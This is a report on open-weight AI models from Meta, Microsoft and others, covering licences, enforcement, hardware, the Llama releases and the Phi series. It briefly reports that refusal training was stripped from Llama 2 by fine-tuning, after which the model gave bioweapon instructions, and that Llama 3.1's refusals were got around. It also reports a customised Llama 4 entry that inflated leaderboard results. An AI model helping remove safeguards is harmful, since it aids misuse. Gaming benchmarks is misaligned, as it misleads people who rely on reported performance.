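# Open-weight AI models from large technology firms: misuse, competition, access and the policy response

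## What is an open-weight release, and what does its maker give up?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the file and run it. Meta has done this with its Llama models, Microsoft with Phi, Google with Gemma, Nvidia with Nemotron, Alibaba with Qwen and OpenAI with gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and sells access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Supporters of publishing weights cite competition, privacy and wider access, while critics cite misuse that nobody can stop once the file is public. Much of the dispute depends on what the file contains and what a developer can still do after others have it.

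### What a person can do with the weights

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and produces a prediction of the text that should follow. The weights (also called parameters) are the numbers it multiplies by. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes them as arrays of numbers, often billions in all, that start out random and that training adjusts until the predictions improve. A separate program has to carry out the operations, but anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that program without much trouble, so for practical purposes they have the model.

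A customer of a closed service sends text and gets text back. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, without sending requests to anyone else, or pay whichever hosting company is cheapest. They can read the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, to teach it a specialist vocabulary or change how it responds, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but the customer's data then passes through the provider's servers and the provider decides what to allow. Someone with the weights can also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same original, and share the modified model with others.

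Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built in 2023 by training Meta's Llama on answers collected from OpenAI. Developers also distill their own models. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters released in August 2026, from its more capable Muse Spark, according to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*.

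### From internal use to full open source

Open and closed are the ends of a range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access that people in the field still use:

- fully closed, where only the developer's own staff use the model
- gradual or staged access, where the developer widens the circle over time
- hosted access, where the public uses the model through the developer's own interface
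- cloud or API access, where other companies' software sends requests to the model
- downloadable access, where the weights themselves go out
- fully open, where the training data, code and documentation go out too

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes downloads available to anyone from gated downloads, where the developer first decides who may have the file. A developer can vet the users of a hosted model in the same way. Hosted arrangements are usually called structured access, a term from the researcher Toby Shevlane. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer supplies capabilities through an interface it controls so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

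The six levels in the list are unevenly spaced because some moves between them can't be undone. A firm can tighten or close a hosted service whenever it likes, and it can move from a hosted service to a public download in an afternoon. It cannot move back, because deleting the file from its own site doesn't remove the copies other people have made. Gating the download helps only as long as every approved recipient keeps the file private.

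The terms used for the most open releases are contested. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under version 1.0, anyone may use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must release on open terms the weights, the complete code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, provided that it describes where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

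Most large firms' releases don't meet the requirements for data and code, whatever their licence. Meta put Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source licence, but the model card covers the training data in one sentence, which mentions publicly available data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products. That is too little detail for anyone to rebuild the model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, nonetheless used "open source" in the headline of its announcement, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Llama 4, from April 2025, doesn't meet the licence requirement either, and OSAI Index's *Llama 4* records a similarly vague description of its data. Nvidia's Nemotron comes closer. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) places it between the two categories because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it.

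The difference between open-weight and fully open models matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and then tracked, across successive saved copies, how the model memorised and forgot them. That experiment required more than the weights, but the weights are enough for running, fine-tuning and merging a model, and so for most of the activities at issue in debates about misuse.

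### What the licences forbid

The MIT licence, which Microsoft uses for its Phi models, lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive and also allows use for any purpose, but it requires people to mark the files they change. It also grants an explicit patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes their own patents.

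Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its "sole discretion". A company that passes that threshold later doesn't need one, and the clause in effect applies only to a handful of Meta's largest rivals. Anyone who distributes a model built with Llama 4, or trained on its outputs, must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. This is less restrictive than the Llama 2 licence, which banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve any other large language model.

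The agreement also makes Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) part of the contract. The policy forbids crimes such as fraud, trafficking and writing malware, and it forbids removing the model's safety measures. It also forbids much that is lawful in many places, including military work, operating critical infrastructure and presenting the model's output as human-made. People and companies based in the European Union get no rights under the policy to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

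Restrictions like these led the Open Source Initiative, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, to reject Meta's use of the term "open source" for the earlier Llama 3 models, whose licences restrict who may use them, for what purpose and in which fields. Better drafting wouldn't resolve the conflict, because open-source licences may not discriminate between fields of use. A developer that wants to ban weapons work, for example, cannot use an open-source licence.

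Most open-weight releases use permissive licences. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. They found 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 21.2% of the 500 had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in their documentation. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards don't refer to it, and most Qwen models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which Chae and colleagues interpret as leaving no legal room for such limits. Meta moved in the same direction when it chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer.

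### Enforcing a licence against a stranger

Someone who downloads Llama 4 under a false name, removes its refusals and uses it to write malware has broken Meta's policy in several ways. What can Meta do about it?

A developer trying to enforce its licence would first turn to copyright, since a licence ordinarily permits what copyright would otherwise prevent. But copyright protects human authorship, and an automatic process produces the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers probably hold no copyright in them, in which case the licence permits little that copyright would have prevented. No court has settled the point. The Open Source Initiative also leaves it open, allowing in its own definition that weights "may be free by their nature".

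That leaves contract law. By its own terms, the Llama 4 agreement binds anyone who clicks to accept it or merely uses the files. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never had to look at. A contract also binds only those who enter into it, and a file can change hands many times. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, reports a further argument that the first downloader has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next one and that the developer cannot sue the next one directly. In practice, people often drop the terms when they pass a model on. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) describes people republishing fine-tuned versions of restricted models under Apache 2.0, which the original licences don't permit.

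Even a perfect contract can be enforced only against someone the developer can identify, and the developer of a downloaded model usually has no way of learning that misuse happened, let alone who did it. Meta may terminate the licence and require the user to delete the model, but it can't check whether the user has done so. Where the authorities have acted, they have relied on ordinary law. The San Francisco City Attorney, for example, sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make non-consensual intimate images. Henderson and Lemley want more reliance on law, with statutes that separate good uses from bad ones, and they advise policymakers to take promises of private enforcement "with a grain of salt".

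The commercial terms probably do constrain the firms they target. A company with 700 million users is easy to find, has lawyers who read licences, and would rather avoid a test case in court. The safety terms are aimed at people who mostly cannot be found, and they add very little to the criminal law that already applies to those people.

### What the developer loses

A closed provider can limit misuse because users reach the model only through its service. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a news summary. The maker of a downloaded model can't see requests or close accounts. The download also doesn't include the maker's filters, because they are separate programs that run around the model. Meta's card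 for Muse Glimmer recommends that deployers add "additional guardrails", but they are free to ignore the advice. The only safeguard included in the weights is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which a user can try to remove by fine-tuning.

Many users want this loss of oversight, because monitoring for misuse means reading customers' requests, some of them confidential. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its records from the developer, but a malware writer can hide their work by doing the same. There is no obvious way to give the hospital this privacy and deny it to the malware writer.

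The maker also gives up the ability to update every copy of the model. When a closed provider fixes a fault, every user has the fix at once. After releasing Muse Glimmer, Meta found that the early files carried a faulty template, the piece of text that formats a conversation for the model, which could give the model conflicting instructions about how hard to reason. Meta added a line to the model card asking people to download the files again. That fault was trivial, but Meta's options would have been much the same if it had discovered a dangerous capability that testing had missed, and the people most interested in that capability would have had a reason to keep the old file. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), which favours open-weight releases, acknowledges that the developer cannot recall a downloaded model and that there is no "kill switch".

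### Who can run what

"Anyone can download it" is true of every open-weight model. "Anyone can run it" depends mostly on memory, since the machine needs to hold all the weights at once to run at a useful speed. A rough rule gives the amount:

memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. Each weight takes one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB at 4 bits. *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the project page of the Chinese company Z.ai, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, which would take about 744 GB at 8 bits.

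| Model and precision | The rule gives | Published figure | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, 4-bit | 15 GB | 16.8 GB file | one 24 GB graphics card |
| Muse Glimmer, 16-bit | 60 GB | 64 GB of graphics memory | one 80 GB data-centre chip |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 744 GB | about 893 GB | a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| GLM-5.2, 16-bit | 1,488 GB | about 1,790 GB | generally several servers |

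The published figures are higher because 4-bit formats keep some weights at greater precision and because a model needs extra memory while running. The GLM-5.2 numbers come from a user's post on Hugging Face and are almost exactly a fifth above the rule in both rows, so the poster probably added a standard allowance.

The first row describes a gaming computer. Meta found that the 4-bit Muse Glimmer also runs on a MacBook with an M4 Max chip, at about 24 tokens (word fragments) a second, and that compression lowers its performance on 15 benchmarks by about 1%. GLM-5.2 at 8 bits needs a data-centre machine, such as Dell's XE9680 server with H200 chips, which Dell's page for the model, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists as compatible. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may use different ones.

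Changing a model takes more hardware than running it. For Muse Glimmer at 16 bits, Hugging Face puts the practical minimum at one 80 GB H100 chip for light fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, and eight for retraining every weight. Few people own such chips, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. Most people who want to use the largest models will also rent hardware or go through a hosting company. A host can see requests and close accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can, but the developer has no say in whether it does, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can take the same weights to another.

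## How did Meta's Llama releases change the argument?

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

The first big public dispute over releasing a language model came four years before Llama. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could write reasonable text on a familiar topic about half the time, but declined to release it. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It instead published a version less than a tenth of the size. Its researchers knew that other groups could build an equivalent, but hoped to keep the number of such groups small at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

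Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one by one and let selected partners study the ones it still held back. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model that November. This was an early case of reasoning about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do. A developer who reasons this way can find every release acceptable if each step is small enough, even if the steps together add a lot of risk.

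Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. People who favoured caution took the episode as a template. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford University report, recommended that independent auditors examine models during staged releases and suggested a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Sceptics saw GPT-2 as a false alarm. The model was too weak to settle the matter, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable. OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service in 2020.

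### LLaMA leaks

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most benchmark tests and could run on a single graphics chip. They had trained small models on far more text than was usual for their size, which costs more during training but makes the finished model cheap to run. Training the largest version took about three weeks on 2,048 data-centre chips, an expense that anyone who had the model file could avoid.

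Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited researchers to apply for access to the model, which the company would grant case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". It also sent takedown notices that called the copies copyright infringement. Henderson and Lemley think nobody owns copyright in weights, which would make that claim uncertain. One copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but the others kept spreading.

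Solaiman recounts an earlier leak, in 2022. Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. After the LLaMA leak, it was hard to argue that a firm could give weights to many outsiders and still control who had them.

People disagreed about how much the leak mattered. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been forecasting a wave of malicious use for some time, but nobody seemed to have documented a case. Stella Biderman, who directs the open research group EleutherAI, worried instead that companies would stop trusting academics with their models.

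The benefits appeared sooner than the harms. LLaMA could predict text but lacked the further training that makes a chatbot, and hobbyists and universities began adding what was missing. A Google researcher listed the results in an internal memo that leaked that May, which SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Ten days after LLaMA's weights leaked, Stanford released Alpaca, which followed instructions, and another developer soon reproduced the method in hours on one gaming graphics card. By 18 March LLaMA ran at a usable speed on a MacBook. In April a Berkeley team trained Koala for about $100. More than half the time, people in the team's tests either preferred Koala's answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference.

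The memo concluded that Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage and that Meta was the "one clear winner", because people around the world were now improving its model for free. This was one employee's opinion, and SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, said it disagreed. Which of two short answers people prefer is also a weak test of a model's ability. The commercial prediction turned out badly, since Meta's rivals went on to earn more by selling access to closed models. But the memo let supporters of open weights argue from evidence, for the first time, that outside developers could improve a model quickly.

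### Two senators write to Zuckerberg

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They conceded that full access to a model permits research that a closed service doesn't, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could entrench those companies. But they complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and had published almost nothing about the model's risks. Among other things, they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered hosted access instead, and whether it had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to release.

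To show that LLaMA lacked protections, the senators described asking both it and ChatGPT for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and begs for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and LLaMA had no such training, though Meta chose to release it that way. The senators' better argument was that a released model, unlike a hosted one, "will always be available to bad actors".

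Zuckerberg declined to comment, though he told staff that Meta remained committed to open science, so the defence of LLaMA's release came mostly from outsiders. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was weaker than the biggest closed models and not dramatically larger than EleutherAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. He thought withholding LLaMA would have changed little, because a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published Falcon, which he considered better. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was rebuilding LLaMA's training data in the open, said spammers already had cheaper methods.

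Manning reasoned as OpenAI had in 2019, but used other developers' models as the baseline. Falcon didn't exist when Meta made its original decision, so it can't justify that decision. His comparison with EleutherAI's model does apply to February 2023, though whether going from 20 to 65 billion parameters was a small step is a matter of judgement.

### Llama 2 and the defence of openness

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. This time it released chatbot versions as well as raw ones, after staff and outside contractors had red-teamed them by trying to provoke harmful answers. *Llama 2* (2023) also describes a guide for developers and sample code for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. In effect, Meta responded to the charges of carelessness and of losing control over distribution by adding precautions and giving up most of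 that control.

Meta (2023) also claimed in its announcement that openness was the safer policy, because outside developers would test the models, find problems and solve them quickly "as a community". This argument is stronger for faults that everyone wants fixed, such as wrong answers or a tendency to insult users, than for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants malware and finds a way to make Llama write it has no reason to report the problem.

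Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The Verge in March, before Meta's announcement, that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). In Britain, Dame Wendy Hall, who co-chaired the government's AI review, compared the release to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the comparison "complete hyperbole" (The Irish Times, 2023, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*). He said the models Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid" and the frightening scenarios concerned models that didn't exist.

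That was probably a fair description of Llama 2, but it will not hold indefinitely as a general defence of open weights, because it gets weaker with each better model.

The senators' question about when a model becomes too capable to release came up again in September, at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives. A Washington Post report in the Press Herald describes the exchange, citing two people familiar with the meeting. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, said his team had stripped the safety training from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. If so, the refusals Harris's team removed had offered little protection. Zuckerberg's argument also applies only while a model provides no more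 than a patient person could find with a search engine.

Zuckerberg came closer to an answer in his prepared remarks for the same meeting, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). He said Meta were "not zealots" about openness and would reconsider if systems approached superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond human level, but he gave no test for telling when that was happening.

He also argued that it was better for American companies to set the technical standard than for others to. Six days later, Meta's chief AI scientist made a more specific claim to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which later events could disprove, unlike most of what either side had said so far. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) said that by publishing current tools, Americans could improve their models faster than others, including potential adversaries, could obtain and build on them.

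### Llama 3.1 405B and Zuckerberg's essay

Until 2024 Meta's open models were well behind the best closed ones. On 23 July that year it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and called it the first open model at the frontier. The developer Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed that its scores were competitive with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maginative's *The Illusion of Open Source AI* objected that it only matched or slightly surpassed GPT-4, which was more than a year old. Later measurements favour Willison. *Llama 3.1-405B*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the model 128 on an index that combines many benchmarks, level with GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It ranked second of the 67 models the group was tracking when it came out. Meta had only caught up with GPT-4's generation, but the closed developers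 hadn't moved far beyond it.

This also removed Clegg's defence, since nobody could call the model stupid next to its competitors. Meta now had something like the risk assessment that the senators had found missing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, scientific papers and tools for running code. The teams with Llama didn't do significantly better, and Meta judged the added risk of release to be low. Internet access alone is the right baseline for judging a release, but the study tested only the planning of an attack, and a result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a small effect.

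Zuckerberg published an essay on the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which became the standard statement of the case for open weights. He began with the early days of high-performance computing, when large companies each built a closed version of the Unix operating system. Linux, which was open, then became cheaper, more adaptable and eventually better. He expected AI to develop in the same way and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year.

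Hyperdimensional's response, *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"*, endorsed the comparison to Linux and praised Meta for publishing its methods in detail. But Llama and Linux are developed differently. Linux improves because its maintainers merge changes from thousands of contributors, all of whom can read the source, into one program. People fine-tuned Llama in thousands of ways, but Meta trained each new generation itself, with little outside involvement, on data it didn't publish.

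Next he said that developers want to adapt models to their own work, keep control of sensitive data, avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or rules, and pay less. He put the cost of running the 405-billion-parameter model at about half that of using GPT-4o. This part of the essay drew the least opposition. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was scathing about the rest of the essay, granted the advantages in cost, privacy and freedom of action, and expected people to use the model mainly for distilling and fine-tuning new ones.

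Meta also had its own interest in releasing Llama openly. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's control over its phones had limited what Meta could build, and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving models away doesn't undercut its revenue as it would for a company that sells access to them. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* noted that a free model of similar quality is bad for rivals charging $20 a month.

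In the last part of the essay, on safety, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate harm. He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because more people examine them. For deliberate harm, he proposed first asking whether a model helps more than a quick internet search would. If individuals or small groups did misuse a model, he argued, governments and large institutions could stop them using the same generation of models and much more computing power.

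Maginative objected that users had got around Llama 3.1's refusals before its official release, and pointed out that Google could switch off its Gemini image generator when it went wrong, an option Meta had given up. The argument about computing power also holds only if the better-equipped side is defending what attackers target. Meta can run an enormous number of copies of Llama to look for flaws in its own software, but that doesn't help a small hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates.

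Zuckerberg separately addressed the argument that American models should be closed to keep them from China. He thought this would fail, because the weights fit on a portable drive and Chinese spies are good at stealing from technology companies. He expected that closing the models would leave them with a few large firms and America's adversaries, while universities, start-ups and allies went without. Much like LeCun, he preferred to publish and stay ahead by moving faster. But even if theft is likely, it takes effort and the thief may be caught. Publication immediately gives the weights to every state and group that could not have stolen them. Mowshowitz added that Meta's licence conditions wouldn't stop anyone, "especially those overseas including in China".

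### A military chatbot built on Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research body, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. Their paper had come out in June, before Llama 3.1. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT answered questions and helped to gather and process intelligence. The researchers hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

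According to the paper, ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The researchers didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone in the army was using it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much. Meta told Reuters that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

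Three days later, on 4 November, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Its policy banned military uses, so it made an exception for these agencies and contractors, which it soon extended to close American allies. The timing was probably at least partly damage control, but Meta would have needed more than a weekend to arrange partnerships with more than a dozen contractors.

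ChatBIT is direct evidence that Llama's licence doesn't bind a foreign army, because researchers with military ties used Llama for work the licence forbade and published their results openly. Opponents of open weights also took it as confirmation that Meta was arming China, but it isn't good evidence that China gained a military capability. Nobody outside has tested ChatBIT, and the model underneath it was small and more than a year old by then. Withholding Llama 2 would not have left the researchers without a base model, because Alibaba and other Chinese firms had published models of similar size in 2023. The more serious worry was what a hostile military could do with a much stronger model, which we can't judge from this case.

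The exception for American agencies also changed Meta's position. In 2023 the company had talked mostly about science, start-ups and community testing. Now it was also presenting Llama as a national asset, under a licence that allowed or barred military use depending on which country's military was involved.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger model called Behemoth (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026). By then Meta was no longer the obvious leader among open developers. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming. Unlike Scout and Maverick, R1 was trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

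Meta's announcement reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put it in second place. But the entry was an "experimental chat version", different from the Maverick that people could download. Users noticed that the experimental version gave longer, chattier answers with a lot of emoji. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to please voters, and LMArena tightened its rules. The technology site TechCrunch reported that the downloadable Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

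A rumour also spread that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it and attributed the uneven early results to hosting companies that hadn't yet set the models up properly. LeCun, who had left Meta by then, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. His account is consistent with the LMArena entry but doesn't support the rumour about training.

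The affair supports one of Zuckerberg's arguments. Because the weights were public, outsiders could run Maverick themselves and see that it didn't behave like the model in the rankings. Customers of a closed service would have found it harder to prove that the company had entered a different model from the one it sold.

Llama did not become the most advanced family of models in 2025, as Mark Zuckerberg had forecast it would, and Meta postponed the release of Behemoth. Epoch AI's 2026 listing ranks Llama 3.1 405B 169th of 248. LeCun had told the Senate that American firms would outpace anyone who built on their published work, but within two years Chinese developers were publishing better open models than Meta's. This shows that publishing Llama was not enough to keep the lead. It doesn't show that Llama put the Chinese developers ahead, because they also had plenty of their own research to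 draw on.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. By August 2026, when Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg was arguing for openness again. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg now presented American open models as a way to challenge Chinese ones, whereas the closest competitor to Llama 2 he had mentioned to the senators in September 2023 came from Abu Dhabi.

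## What did Microsoft's Phi series show about small models?

Microsoft researchers built the open-weight Phi models to find out how small a useful model could be, while Meta was scaling Llama up to 405 billion parameters. The first Phi model could only write short pieces of code. Within a year and a half, Phi-4, which fits on a laptop, was matching much larger models on some tests. This matters to regulators because several laws identify the models that need attention by how much computation was used to train them, and Phi models take very little to train.

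### Textbooks instead of the web

Most developers at the time trained models on as much text as they could collect. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that much of the code on the web is poorly suited to teaching a model to program. Many of the samples they examined relied on files stored elsewhere or only set configuration options, and the interesting algorithms were often buried in badly documented functions. They wanted training data more like a good textbook.

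Microsoft's team had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to a beginner, then used the ratings to train a lightweight classifier that filtered more than 35 billion tokens of code down to about 6 billion. Next, GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. Because a model tends to repeat itself when given the same request, the team varied the topic and the intended reader. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 180 million tokens of short exercises with solutions, which the team saved for a final round of fine-tuning.

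The resulting model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and took four days to train on eight chips. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, an open model 12 times larger and trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%. GPT-3.5 solved 47% and GPT-4 solved 67%.

Gunasekar and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 350 million parameters, on different mixtures of data. With unfiltered code, its score levelled off at about 12%. Filtering raised that to almost 18% with less than half as much training, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20%. In the full-size model, the exercises made the biggest difference, raising the score from 29% to 50.6%. Like HumanEval, the exercises give the model a description of a function to complete, so some of that gain probably came from practice with the test's format. The team did remove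 exercises that resembled the test's problems. It kept some details of the data generation secret, so outsiders could use phi-1 but not rebuild it.

### From phi-1 to Aion

Microsoft then applied the method to general language. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly all the benchmarks tested, at less than a fifth of the size. *Small but Significant* (2025) reports that Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 56.7 on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.8. Phi-3 followed in April 2024 in sizes from 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), the smallest version scored 69% on MMLU, which made it competitive with GPT-3.5 though it could run on a smartphone.

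Phi-4 came out in December 2024 with 14 billion parameters and an MMLU score of 84.8, compared with 88.1 for GPT-4o. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Each started from "seeds", such as good passages from web pages, books and code. A language model rewrote these as exercises or discussions, then criticised and revised the results. The team generated several answers to each seed question taken from websites. It dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and also dropped those whose answers were completely inconsistent.

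Abdin and colleagues think synthetic text can be easier for a model to learn from than human writing. A person's solution to a maths problem may begin with the answer, which a model predicting one token at a time can't work out at that point, whereas a solution written by a model proceeds in an order that another model can follow. Earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4's capabilities, but Phi-4 outperformed its teacher model in some areas. It scored 80.4 on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 74.6 for GPT-4o.

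In 2025 Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4 on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. The newest Phi model appears to be Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, from March 2026, which also handles images. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a compact model for tasks such as science problems and reading computer screens. The Phi models' licences have stayed loose. Microsoft offers Phi-2 under the MIT licence, as it does Phi-4, according to The Stack's *Microsoft open-sources Phi-4 model*. VentureBeat's *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think* calls the newest model's licence "permissive".

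Microsoft has since published another small open-weight model, Aion Instruct. It has 2.3 billion parameters and an MIT licence, and in November 2026 it replaced Phi-4-mini as the Edge browser's built-in model, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*. Microsoft considers it comparable to Phi-4-mini on everyday tasks such as summarising, and it runs on machines without a graphics card. It is also due to replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model in Windows. Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, calls it a new model and warns developers that add-ons trained for Phi Silica will need work. Microsoft had promised a technical report but not published it by mid-November, so it isn't clear how much of Phi's training method went into Aion. The company's more ambitious models are called MAI, and Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models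 at scalable price-performance* (2026) markets them by comparing their prices with those of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

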